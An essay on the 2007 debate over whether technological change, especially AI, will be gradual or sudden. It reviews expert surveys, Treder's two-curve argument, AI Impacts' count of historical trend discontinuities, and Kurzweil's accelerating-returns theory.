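# Gradual or sudden technological change: the 2007 debate and how it has been tested since

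## The two views in 2007

People who forecast technology have long disagreed about whether change will be gradual or sudden. Many expect inventions to keep arriving at roughly the same pace, with institutions adjusting to them as they come. Others expect a short period in which some new technology alters human life so much that past experience stops being a guide. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now the usual candidate, though genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) have also been candidates. The disagreement matters for policy because a government that expects gradual change can wait and regulate what appears, while one that expects sudden change has to prepare for something nobody has seen yet.

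Mike Treder (2007) described both positions in a short column, *Sudden Step or Gradual Rise?*, and proposed that both could be correct. He distinguished progress in a technology from change in the society that uses it, a distinction that is easy to lose in arguments about whether the future will be "sudden". Nearly two decades of evidence have come in since he wrote.

### Treder's two camps

Treder was executive director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) and a fellow at the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In IEET's *Turn on the Nanotech High Beams*, he described CRN as a nonprofit think tank on the societal implications of advanced nanotechnology. He was most concerned about molecular manufacturing, the proposed use of machines to build products by placing atoms or molecules under programmed control. Treder published the column on 16 July 2007 in a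 series that CRN supplied to the website Nanotechnology Now, and IEET published it two days later.

He attributed one view to "what appears to be the majority" of scientists, politicians, business leaders and commentators. They expected continuing breakthroughs to change society significantly, but thought the overall effect would be "evolutionary, not revolutionary". A small fraction of observers, many of them researchers, educators or entrepreneurs, thought that ever faster change could end in a disruptive break. They thought genetic engineering, AI or nanotechnology might set off this break, and that society, and perhaps human beings, could not be the same afterwards.

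Treder cited no survey for his claim about the majority, which he qualified with the word "appears". The claim was at least plausible in his own field. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* laid out two decades of development in four "evolutionary stages", with products worth about $1 trillion to the world economy by 2015. This was a forecast of a large industry rather than a break in history. However, "evolutionary" and "revolutionary" were already loaded terms. In June 2007 Nanowerk (2007), a nanotechnology news site, reported that people who wanted to talk about a tabletop factory had begun calling the existing business of coatings and stain-resistant trousers "evolutionary nanotechnology", and their own subject "revolutionary". Treder was not neutral in that dispute, as the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology announced on its homepage that November that the next Industrial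 Revolution was "right around the corner".

### What AI researchers expected

For AI there is somewhat better evidence of what the majority thought. In 2006 Dartmouth College hosted AI@50, a conference held fifty years after the summer workshop that founded the field. The living participants of the 1956 workshop attended, along with a group of graduate students on US defence research funding and a few theoreticians. Over three days the organisers asked the audience multiple-choice questions, which they answered on wireless voting devices. The organisers did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained the figures from them and printed a selection in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*.

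One question was how soon machines would "be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". The phrase echoes the founders' 1955 conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence. Another question was when people would understand the brain's architecture, meaning how its control is organised, well enough to build a machine simulation of human thought.

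| Answer | Machines simulate every aspect of intelligence (123 votes) | People understand the brain's architecture well enough (110 votes) |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 5% | 11% |
| 11 to 25 years | 2% | 14% |
| 26 to 50 years | 11% | 22% |
| More than 50 years | 41% | 40% |
| Never | 41% | 14% |

Of the 123 voters, 23 expected full machine intelligence by 2056, and the other 100 put it more than half a century away or ruled it out. The other answers in the table weaken the apparently strong support this gives Treder's majority. Nearly half the voters expected people to understand the brain within fifty years, and 14% answered "never", compared with 41% for machine intelligence. Similarly, 44 of 89 voters thought the basic mental steps of thought would be sufficiently understood within fifty years or already were. A voter might consistently expect people to understand the brain by 2050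 and build the simulation only in 2070, but such a gap less easily explains the lower share of "never" answers.

The word "every" may have strongly affected the answers. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, a page in a collection of AI forecasts, reports the researcher Luke Muehlhauser's suggestion that some voters took the question to be partly about machine consciousness. He also thought that many of the voters were probably college students. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving makes a related complaint about early polls of this type, that attending a conference is not an objective test of expertise. A worse problem for this report is that none of the three questions was about speed, so somebody who chose "more than 50 years" could still have expected the change to be sudden.

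The profession had not always been so cautious. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Müller and Bostrom reprint his figures as percentages, but they add up to 62 and are more likely to be head counts. On that reading, 1 person chose ten years, 17 chose twenty, 19 chose fifty and 25 chose longer. Some 60% therefore expected human-level machines within fifty years, compared with 19% at Dartmouth a generation later. The samples and the wording differ too much for a precise comparison, but a decline is what one would expect after three decades of unmet early promises.

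Müller and Bostrom were the first to ask directly about suddenness, in a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They told respondents to suppose that machines could already do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then asked how likely it was that machines far better than every human in most professions would follow within two years, and within thirty. The median answers were 10% and 75%. Among the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors, the medians were 5% and 50%. Only 31% of those invited took part, and many belonged to groups with a prior interest in the subject. Still, the survey is the closest thing to a measurement of Treder's two camps. It puts most respondents on the gradual side but does not make the sudden side absurd.

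Between the two polls, the field's professional body, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held a more deliberate inquiry. Its president commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008, partly in response to popular talk of machines escaping human control. According to AAAI, the panel's 25 members, counting its two chairs, included Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz, Sebastian Thrun and Andrew Ng, and most of the panel met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. One focus group dealt with pace and control, and another with the nature and timing of potentially disruptive advances.

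*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), written by the panel's chairs, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, each generation faster than the last. The panel was equally sceptical about large-scale loss of control, and it suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman contrasted AI with recombinant DNA research, which had moved so alarmingly fast that biologists called the 1975 Asilomar meeting. They wrote that AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" and that its practitioners found the pace somewhat disappointing.

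This is better evidence of expert opinion than a show of hands at a conference, since the members were eminent and had spent months on the subject, but it is also vaguer. Horvitz and Selman reported no vote or probabilities, so a reader cannot tell whether "overall" allows for two dissenters or ten. Some panelists wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion", which is odd given the confident view of its likelihood. The report was interim, and AAAI's page for the panel lists no final version.

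### The minority and its three schools

The small fraction of observers who expected a break disagreed about what it would be. Many of them used the word "singularity" for a period, hoped for or feared, when technology changes too fast or too deeply for people to foresee or follow. In September 2007, two months after Treder's column, about 600 of them gathered in San Francisco for the second Singularity Summit. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which wanted to make sure any smarter-than-human machine would be friendly to people, hosted the event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the institute's founders, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools in his talk.

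Yudkowsky (2007) called one of the two views Accelerating Change. Its proponents, of whom the inventor Ray Kurzweil is the best known, hold that technological change feeds on itself and therefore speeds up, while people intuitively expect the next few decades to bring about as much change as the last few did. The strong form of the view adds that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, and can therefore be predicted.

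*Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007), a report on the meeting for Reason magazine, describes the other two schools. The Event Horizon school goes back to the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write convincingly about a future with minds greater than human ones, because people would be to those minds as ants are to people. The Intelligence Explosion school takes its idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who reasoned that if intelligence produces technology, and technology can improve intelligence, the resulting feedback loop could make a machine far more intelligent than humans.

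Treder put everyone who expected a "discontinuity" into a single camp, but this was a loose grouping because the three schools made different claims. Kurzweil's smooth exponential curve contains no break, and only looks as if it does to someone who expected a straight line. Vinge's point is about what people can foresee, and it would hold even if the greater minds took a century to arrive. Only Good's loop is an argument that the rate of progress would change at a particular moment, when machines begin to do the improving. Yudkowsky told the meeting that the schools neither implied nor required one another but did support each other. That overstates the support between Kurzweil and Vinge, since a curve reliable enough to date the arrival of AI fits poorly with the claim that nobody can foresee what happens beyond a certain point.

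The speakers did agree that AI would arrive soon. Bailey reports that Kurzweil expected it before 2030, and that Peter Voss, who ran a company called Adaptive A.I., thought it was "almost certainly" less than ten years away and quite likely less than five. Comparing these dates with the poll at Dartmouth about fourteen months earlier shows a clear gap between the camps, but the gap is more about when AI would arrive than about whether the change would be gradual or sudden.

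### Two curves

Treder reconciled the camps by drawing two lines on one graph, one for technical progress (how fast a technology improves) and one for social change (how much it alters people's lives). He argued that there is no reason to expect the lines to look alike, because the effect of a technical advance can be anything from negligible to extreme. Laboratories could then make steady progress, as the majority expected, while society experienced a sudden disruption, as the minority expected.

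Treder assumed steady technological progress and did not argue for it. He knew Kurzweil's claim that progress itself was accelerating, but set it aside "for now". His proposal is therefore that abrupt social change remains possible even if technology advances steadily.

Treder's example was the Internet, which existed for a long time before it had any appreciable effect on society. Until the 1990s it affected only a handful of people. Then Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web, a system of linked pages that ordinary users could read, and what Treder called huge changes followed. Most of the engineering that a web-dependent society would need had been in place well before then, and in his account the Web was the catalyst that released its effects. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) makes the same point more generally, saying that a technology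 can be disruptive without being radical or novel as engineering.

The Web is a good example, but it proves a little less than Treder wanted. It clearly changed more than its technical novelty would suggest, but how sudden the change seems depends on when one looks. In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, the economist Robin Hanson recalled that during the dotcom boom people made dramatic claims about the Internet's social effects and a "new economy" with new rules, and that after the crash people ridiculed those claims. An observer in 2001 might have dismissed the Web as hype. The changes Treder saw around him in 2007 had taken more than a decade to spread, which is quick for a society but hardly sudden.

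Technology can also change quickly while its effects arrive slowly. David Rejeski, a technology policy analyst at the Wilson Center in Washington, cited Bhaskar Chakravorti's joke law that technology affects markets at only half the speed of Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In nanotechnology, Rejeski found a lag of ten to twelve years between an invention and its arrival on the market. Bailey reports that Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, told the Singularity Summit that computing had far surpassed what a 1986 Arthur C. Clarke novel described, yet the world economy had grown at a steady 1.6% or so a year over the past century, and life expectancy had not risen any faster either. Kurzweil answered that his claims were mainly about information technology, and that economic statistics miss how much better products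 have become.

Separating the curves shows that steady progress in the laboratory does not imply steady change outside it, but does not by itself favour a sudden future. The effects of a given technology may arrive close together or spread out over time. Horvitz and Selman give an example of the difference between the curves without remarking on it. In the passage where they called AI's progress graceful, they also noted that the fielding of real-world applications was accelerating.

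Another danger is that a theory with two free lines can fit anything. In March 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, accused nanotechnology's enthusiasts of presenting the field as both revolutionary and nothing very new. Treder can answer that he called the progress familiar and the effects revolutionary. But that answer is only useful if he says beforehand which advance will be the catalyst, which he did. He wrote that CRN considered molecular manufacturing to have the greatest potential to cause massive changes in the shortest time, and added that CRN might be wrong.

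The column once contained more on this. IEET's copy refers to "four scenarios above", in each of which steady technical progress produces a specific advance that sets off dramatic change, but the scenarios are missing. The summary in Nanotechnology Now's index of CRN columns also omits them, and the full original does not seem to survive online. Treder compares molecular manufacturing with "all these emerging technologies", so the four scenarios presumably involved different technologies, but their details are unknown.

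### What "sudden" can mean

Much of the confusion between the camps comes from the word itself, which has more than one meaning. A discontinuity, or jump, is progress on a measure that arrives far earlier than its past trend implied. Its size is given in years of progress at the old rate. For example, suppose a machine's speed has doubled every two years for decades, and an inventor then builds one 32 times faster than the last. That is five doublings at once, which would have taken ten years at the old rate, so it is a discontinuity of ten years. The old rate may resume afterwards.

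A change of slope is a lasting rise or fall in the rate of progress. If the doubling time falls from two years to one and stays there, after ten years the machines are 1,024 times faster than at the start, instead of the 32 times faster that the old trend would have made them. They are again ten years ahead, but no single machine made a leap. In an earlier column, IEET's *Next Big Thing*, Treder quoted Hanson's remark that the growth of the world economy looks surprisingly steady over the last century, although the rate has changed on rare occasions further back. Hanson thought that another such change could leave the economy doubling in a month or less.

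A threshold effect can make steady, predictable technological progress cause a sudden change in demand. A machine might double in speed every two years, exactly as forecast, but be useless for a certain job until it can keep pace with a human worker. Employers would ignore it for years, then all want one once it passed that level. Treder's second curve is most persuasive for threshold effects, though his own example is not purely one, because the Web was an additional invention and not just a faster Internet.

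Each of these patterns can occur in a technology or in society, and a claim about the technology is not evidence about society, or vice versa. For example, a laboratory record may jump without changing daily life, and a machine whose performance improved smoothly for thirty years may cause employment in a trade to collapse.

People also confuse whether a break will come with when it will come. In *Underrating the Mid-Range*, Treder (2008) expected little to astonish anyone within five years and took enormous change over fifty to a hundred years to be "beyond argument". He believed people underrated the change that would come in five to twenty years, which from October 2008 means roughly 2013 to 2028. A Dartmouth voter who answered "more than 50 years" could have agreed with him entirely about the long run and still, for practical purposes in 2007, been on the opposite side of the debate.

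Evidence may not be able to settle some of the dispute. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are fundamentally subjective, philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change rather than about the machines. That seems right about the claim that society "cannot be the same afterward", for which Treder proposed no measure. Their argument is less convincing where records exist. With a long enough series of past figures, anyone can check whether a technology ran ahead of its trend, by how many years, and how often that has happened.

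## How often past technologies jumped: a study of 38 trends

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, searched historical data on many technologies for such jumps. It wanted to know whether machine performance was likely to jump on the way to human level. Its researchers reasoned that other technologies would supply a base rate, meaning how often such jumps had happened before, which they could adjust for whatever is special about AI. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), updated until 2020, covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic.

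### Turning a record into years

The researchers first collected suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* reports about ninety suggestions, about fifty of which were still unexamined or only partly examined at the end of 2019.

For each case, the researchers then looked for a measure with usable data. This was hard because a technology can improve in several ways, and a jump on one measure does not imply a jump on the others. A new cotton gin (a machine that separates cotton fibre from the seeds), for example, might raise the pounds a worker can clean in a day, lower the cost of producing a dollar's worth of cotton, or injure fewer people. The researchers often chose a measure based on what data was available, and they left out measures that would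 jump for trivial reasons, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to one researcher's street.

Next they needed a past rate of progress. At each new data point they judged whether the figures so far looked linear (the same amount of progress each year) or exponential (the same percentage), and they leaned towards exponential in ambiguous cases. They took the average rate between the first and last points of the period they thought relevant. One surprising record did not change the rate they expected in future, but two in a row did. The size of a jump is then:

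discontinuity = (new record − last record) ÷ old yearly rate − years since the last record

In AI Impacts' example, the record is 600 units and has been rising by two units a year, then reaches 800 five years later. At the old rate, the 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses percentage growth instead. If the record had been growing by a third of one per cent a year, which is also two units a year at 600, going from 600 to 800 would take about 86 years and the discontinuity would be about 81 years.

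The formula subtracts the elapsed time, so catching up with the old trend does not count as a jump. If a record stands for a century and the next one falls exactly on that trend, the discontinuity is zero.

AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "moderate" if it is between 10 and 100 years and "large" if it is 100 years or more. A researcher judged from the earlier data whether a discontinuity was "robust", meaning that the new point was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. A point 150 years ahead of a sparse and erratic series is large but not robust.

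### Ten events

The 38 trends contained 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, and 63 events produced them, since one event can move several trends. Most of the discontinuities were in trends too unclear for the departure to be very surprising. *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), whose first-named author is Katja Grace, lists the ten events that produced a jump both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of past progress |
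|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
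| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large robust jump. Averaging the trends' separate rates gives about a 0.1% chance of one in any given year, or roughly 1% per decade. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives only about 0.02%, because a few series run back thousands of years with hardly any data at the start. Large robust jumps supplied about 14% of the progress in an average trend, so even in this collection most progress came in smaller steps or less clear-cut jumps.

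Several of the ten events had little to do with new knowledge. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a ship that size was a good idea. Its holds were never full, it lost money for years, and it ended up laying telegraph cable. Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away with the Paris Gun, an inaccurate weapon meant to frighten the city's population. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. Nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

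The telegraph was much more useful, but the size of its jump depends on the length of the message. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for a message longer than about 1,400 words. The cable failed after roughly a month. AI Impacts found no discontinuity in the total capacity of transatlantic cables between 1956 and 2018.

Most jumps were in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a building's height. These sixteen trends produced 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Measures closer to the purpose of the activity were smoother, and the three meant to capture overall value, including costs, had no discontinuities, though overall value was also the hardest to measure. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most,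 and there are usually plenty of small improvements to find. The record for Atlantic crossing speed fits this explanation. It rose in much smaller steps while shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, than it did later, when, according to AI Impacts, the record seems to have been less of a goal.

### Why some technologies jumped

Nuclear weapons are the most dramatic modern case. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as powerful as TNT by weight, but by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 about 5 million times. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, or more than 3,000 if one assumes a linear trend or ignores early gunpowder. The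 jump was so large mainly because nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and the size of that difference had nothing to do with the earlier trend in chemical explosives.

Money may have mattered too. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had previously spent on explosives research. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* finds it odd that, in the usual story, slow progress became very fast after America spent so much, but not because of the spending. It suggests that the prospect of fast progress may have led to the spending instead. Physicists mostly came to believe a bomb was feasible from about 1939, and once they expected such a large advance, there was no reason to spend only a little each year.

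The jump disappears if one looks at cost. The early bombs cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT they could replace, excluding development, while TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton (both in 2014 dollars). The comparison is rough because the TNT figure covers only the explosive and not the rest of a conventional bomb, but it gives no sign that nuclear weapons were cheaper in 1945. Somebody who tracked only dollars per ton would have missed a major military change, which was that one aircraft could now destroy a city.

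The speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped with the first transatlantic flight for a different reason, a threshold effect within the technology itself. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown crossed in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' machine of 1903 could manage about 30 miles an hour, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships. Aeroplanes then became faster for sixteen years without affecting the transatlantic record, until one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so and the record rose by all of those gains at once.

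The intercontinental missile is an even purer example, because its range depends on its speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, like a thrown stone, so it has to go very fast to go very far. Grace roughly calculates that it needs about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, while the fastest aircraft in the earlier data reached 288 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that any speed above 2,314 knots would have been a jump of more than a century, so any missile that could make the crossing had to be a jump of at least that size.

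Grace argues that someone watching the trends could have predicted this jump, since rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds and simple physics gave the speed needed for the crossing. She names nobody who made this forecast, and picking the right two trends is much easier in hindsight. Still, some people clearly anticipated both events. The Daily Mail had offered a prize for a transatlantic flight before the First World War delayed the contest, and the first plans for the R-7, the Soviet missile of 1957, called for a speed of 13,000 knots.

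The 1919 flight and its speed did little for ordinary travellers. Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates mass air travel across the ocean from a 1945 flight with 12 passengers, and says that 312,000 people crossed by air in 1950. Shipping companies began to abandon their liner services only in the 1950s, according to The Geography of Transport Systems' *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes*. Here the technical record jumped and people took about thirty years to change how they travelled, whereas Treder expected steady technical progress to have sudden effects.

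The record temperature for superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, jumped and then rose faster than before. From 1911 the record rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year, and the accepted theory appeared to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 physicists found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related one that worked at 93. At the old rate, that 58-kelvin gain would have taken about 141 years. Because it took only one, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* lists it as a 140-year discontinuity. AI Impacts puts the rate after the jump at 5.7 kelvin a year.

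That burst did not last, at least for materials at normal pressure. Sabine's Newsletter reports that researchers in Texas have reached 151 kelvin, beating a record of 133 that had stood since 1993. That gain of 18 kelvin in about three decades is close to the pace before 1986. If the faster rate had continued from 1993, the record would have reached room temperature around 2021.

### Famous inventions without a clear jump

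Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 is a standard example of an invention that changed a society. The Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* says American cotton exports grew from less than 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million by the turn of the century. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* estimates that the machine was only 10 to 25 years ahead of its time in pounds cleaned per worker per day. Two lesser-known gins, from 1747 and 1788, seem to have made far larger jumps, though the records are poor and data may be missing. Some growers kept using the older foot-powered gin for at least sixty years.

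The two accounts can both be right. Exports that are already multiplying quickly will look spectacular over any ten years, and AI Impacts found that production was growing about as fast just before 1793 as just after. But its production series starts in 1790, and three years is very little evidence of a trend. The earlier export figures it used as a check also include an oddly low one for 1790. The historian Angela Lakwete, whose book AI Impacts relied on heavily, also sees continuity in the gin's history.

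Penicillin is more surprising, as AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in US syphilis cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before the drug could have been in wide use. Grace tentatively concluded from the medical literature that penicillin may not have been much more effective than its predecessor in patients who completed the treatment, but was far less unpleasant to take. Doctors had also already made rapid progress, moving from mercury to the first effective drug within a few decades. These findings cover only syphilis, and we can't infer much from them about what penicillin did for infected wounds or pneumonia. But the two cases show that an invention's fame is a poor guide to whether it broke a trend. Grace's own impression was that fame and trend-breaking were loosely connected.

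### Jumps and changes of slope

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace concluded from this that anyone who sees a jump should expect further fast progress, but she warned that this was a quick observation that somebody should check.

Part of the association comes from how discontinuities are calculated. Suppose a trend becomes ten times steeper and the next record arrives two years later. That record contains twenty years of progress at the old rate, so it counts as an 18-year discontinuity, even though no single invention was ahead of the new trend. The record for flight airspeed looks much like this. It had been rising by 16 miles an hour each year, then rose by 129 a year starting with the Fairey Delta 2 in 1956. AI Impacts counts that plane's record as a 19-year jump.

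The figure of 14 out of 15 is the share of slope changes that came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump would want to know how often a steeper slope follows. Of the 20 trends with a discontinuity, 14 had a jump that brought a sharp change of slope. That share is still high, but some of the faster periods were short. Land speed records, for example, rose much faster once jet-propelled cars arrived, then levelled off in 1970 for 27 years, according to a separate AI Impacts list of plateaus.

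### How far to trust the count

AI Impacts acknowledges that it went looking for jumps. People had nominated most of the cases because they looked abrupt, so AI Impacts rightly describes the 32% as something like an upper bound for technological trends in general. But the researchers will also have missed some jumps, which lowers the figure, because they covered some trends for only a short part of their history and dropped many suggestions for lack of data.

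The "robust" criterion reduces 29 events with large jumps to ten, and it depends on Grace's judgement of how each graph looked. She expected that more work might change the list by one or two events, but would be surprised if it gained or lost more than three. That margin is reasonable for a count meant to show whether such events are common, rare or unheard of.

How far a ship was ahead of trend depends heavily on the assumed curve. AI Impacts normally considered only linear and exponential trends, but the Royal Navy's largest warships grew more like a hyperbola. On such a curve the growth rate keeps rising, and size approaches infinity at a fixed date. For example, if size is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present year and *T* the final date, ships double in size each time the remaining years halve. For the navy's ships, *T* was in the late 1860s. Measured against this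 curve, none of them was ten years ahead of trend, and the Great Eastern's lead shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13. Its lead could hardly have been longer, because the curve reaches infinity about that many years later.

The hyperbola fits the past better, which is a reason to take the Great Eastern off the list, but it would have been a terrible forecast. It reaches infinite ship size in the 1860s, whereas on many measures nobody built a ship bigger than the Great Eastern for forty years. Someone who chooses the curve afterwards can remove many jumps.

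Measuring jumps in years of progress makes large jumps easier to achieve in slow trends than in fast ones. If the highest temperature at which materials superconduct rises by 0.41 kelvin a year, a hundred-year jump is 41 kelvin. At 5.7 kelvin a year, it is 570 kelvin, which would require a material that superconducts well above the boiling point of water. A measure that doubles every two years would need fifty doublings at once, an improvement of about a quadrillion times. The absence of hundred-year jumps in computing is therefore not evidence that progress there is gradual. The study's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no jump of even ten years.

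### A second count

Nuño Sempere, who had earlier made an independent study of ship sizes, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about discontinuities. He read briefly about each technology and judged whether it had jumped. He decided that 19 had, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps "big", or 24% of the 50 technologies. He guessed that about a third of those 12 would prove large and robust on closer inspection, which gives 4 in 50, and rounded this to a 10% chance that a technology has such a jump at some point.

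Sempere's sample is fairer, but he had no numerical series for most of the entries, and he suspected that his own interest in discontinuities made him see too many. A researcher from the AI Impacts team objected to his guess of one third, which he had taken from the 32% figure. AI Impacts had also studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought were plausible big jumps, and had found large, robust jumps in three. The researcher still thought the true rate for a single technology was probably lower, because some entries were as broad as robotics, and a broad field is likely to contain a jump somewhere. Sempere checked this and found big jumps in 24% of the broad entries and 24% of the narrow ones, though with only 50 cases the comparison is weak.

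Another critic thought the exercise close to useless. He argued that with enough archives and hindsight, anyone can find some measure that rose smoothly, and that it would be better to ask whether a change was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it. In his example, European shipbuilding may have advanced by small steps, but the change was abrupt for Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. Sempere replied that he had not dismissed jumps in this way. He had counted radar as a discontinuity, although engineers improved it version by version, because it developed so fast in wartime that German submarines became much less effective.

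The critic has a point. Nuclear weapons made a 7,000-year jump on one measure and no visible gain on another. But his proposal shifts the question from technical progress to social change, and Treder wanted to keep the two separate.

*Jolting Technologies* (2025) proposes a formal way to detect periods when progress in AI outruns ordinary exponential growth. It treats capability as a function of time, *C*(*t*), whose first derivative is the rate of improvement and whose second derivative is the acceleration. This would be more consistent than one researcher's judgement, although someone would still have to decide what to include in *C*. It would not have helped with most of AI Impacts' cases, because estimating derivatives requires dense and accurate data, and the series for book production, for example, has one point every fifty or hundred years.

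### What the base rate implies for the 2007 minority

By both counts, large breaks from an established trend are uncommon but real, and they have had several causes. The 2007 minority was proposing something that had happened before.

A single trend has about a 1% chance of jumping per decade, so the chance of seeing a jump depends on how many trends one counts. If genetic engineering, AI and nanotechnology together offered a hundred independent measures, the chance that at least one would jump within ten years would be about 63%. Most such jumps, however, would resemble the Paris Gun rather than the break the minority expected, after which society could not be the same. Of AI Impacts' ten events, only nuclear weapons and perhaps the telegraph come near that description. The study contains too few measures of society at large to give a base rate for that kind of event.

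A similar objection applies to smooth trends. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book warning about smarter-than-human AI, says in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* that extending a line often works reasonably well for a year or two, but doesn't show what height on the graph corresponds to important events. The transatlantic flight required a range of 1,600 miles, which anyone could measure on a map, but there is no agreed figure for machine intelligence.

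A base rate is also only a starting point, which specific knowledge can outweigh. Sempere raised his estimate for AI from 10% to 30%, though he admitted he had no principled method for doing so. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, contrasts forecasters who extrapolate from past AI capabilities with those who reason from first principles, such as the resources a human brain uses. In 1939, a physicist who compared the energy in a uranium nucleus with that in a molecule of TNT could predict the next six years far better than a historian with a thousand years of data on explosives. Whether the minority view in 2007 deserved a higher probability than the base rate therefore depends on whether its holders had an argument as specific as the physicist's.

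## Kurzweil's accelerating curves and dated predictions

Kurzweil believed he had such an argument. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) says he began collecting figures on technology about thirty years earlier to time his own inventions, because he thought most inventions fail by arriving too early or too late. By the time he published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, he had used these figures to turn the idea that technological change feeds on itself into a general theory, the law of accelerating returns. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* also contained more than a hundred predictions for 2009 and about as many for 2019, so his accuracy can be checked.

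### From faster computers to 20,000 years of progress

Kurzweil put the general claim most simply in a panel talk printed as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). He said that the rate of progress doubles about every decade. On that basis the whole twentieth century contained only about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and the twenty-first will contain about 20,000. One can reproduce his total by counting each decade at the rate it reaches by its end:

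10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years

If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is nearer 15,000 years of progress, which hardly affects the argument. The doubling time matters far more, because if the rate doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, the century contains only about 900 years of progress.

Nobody can measure the overall rate of progress, so the doubling time is hard to check. Kurzweil's evidence in the talk was that electricity and the telephone took decades to reach a quarter of Americans, while the Web took a few years. But these figures measure diffusion, the spread of a technology after its invention, and the comparison favours the Web because many households could reach it through telephone lines they already had.

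Kurzweil measured how much computing a dollar buys, starting with the machines that tabulated the 1890 US census. Each kind of machine improves along an S-curve, slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as it nears its limits. Kurzweil argues that these limits create pressure to find a replacement. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they turned to transistors, and later to integrated circuits. Together, the S-curves form one long exponential, and Moore's law is its fifth stage. The trend can therefore outlast any particular technology, as long as a successor arrives each time.

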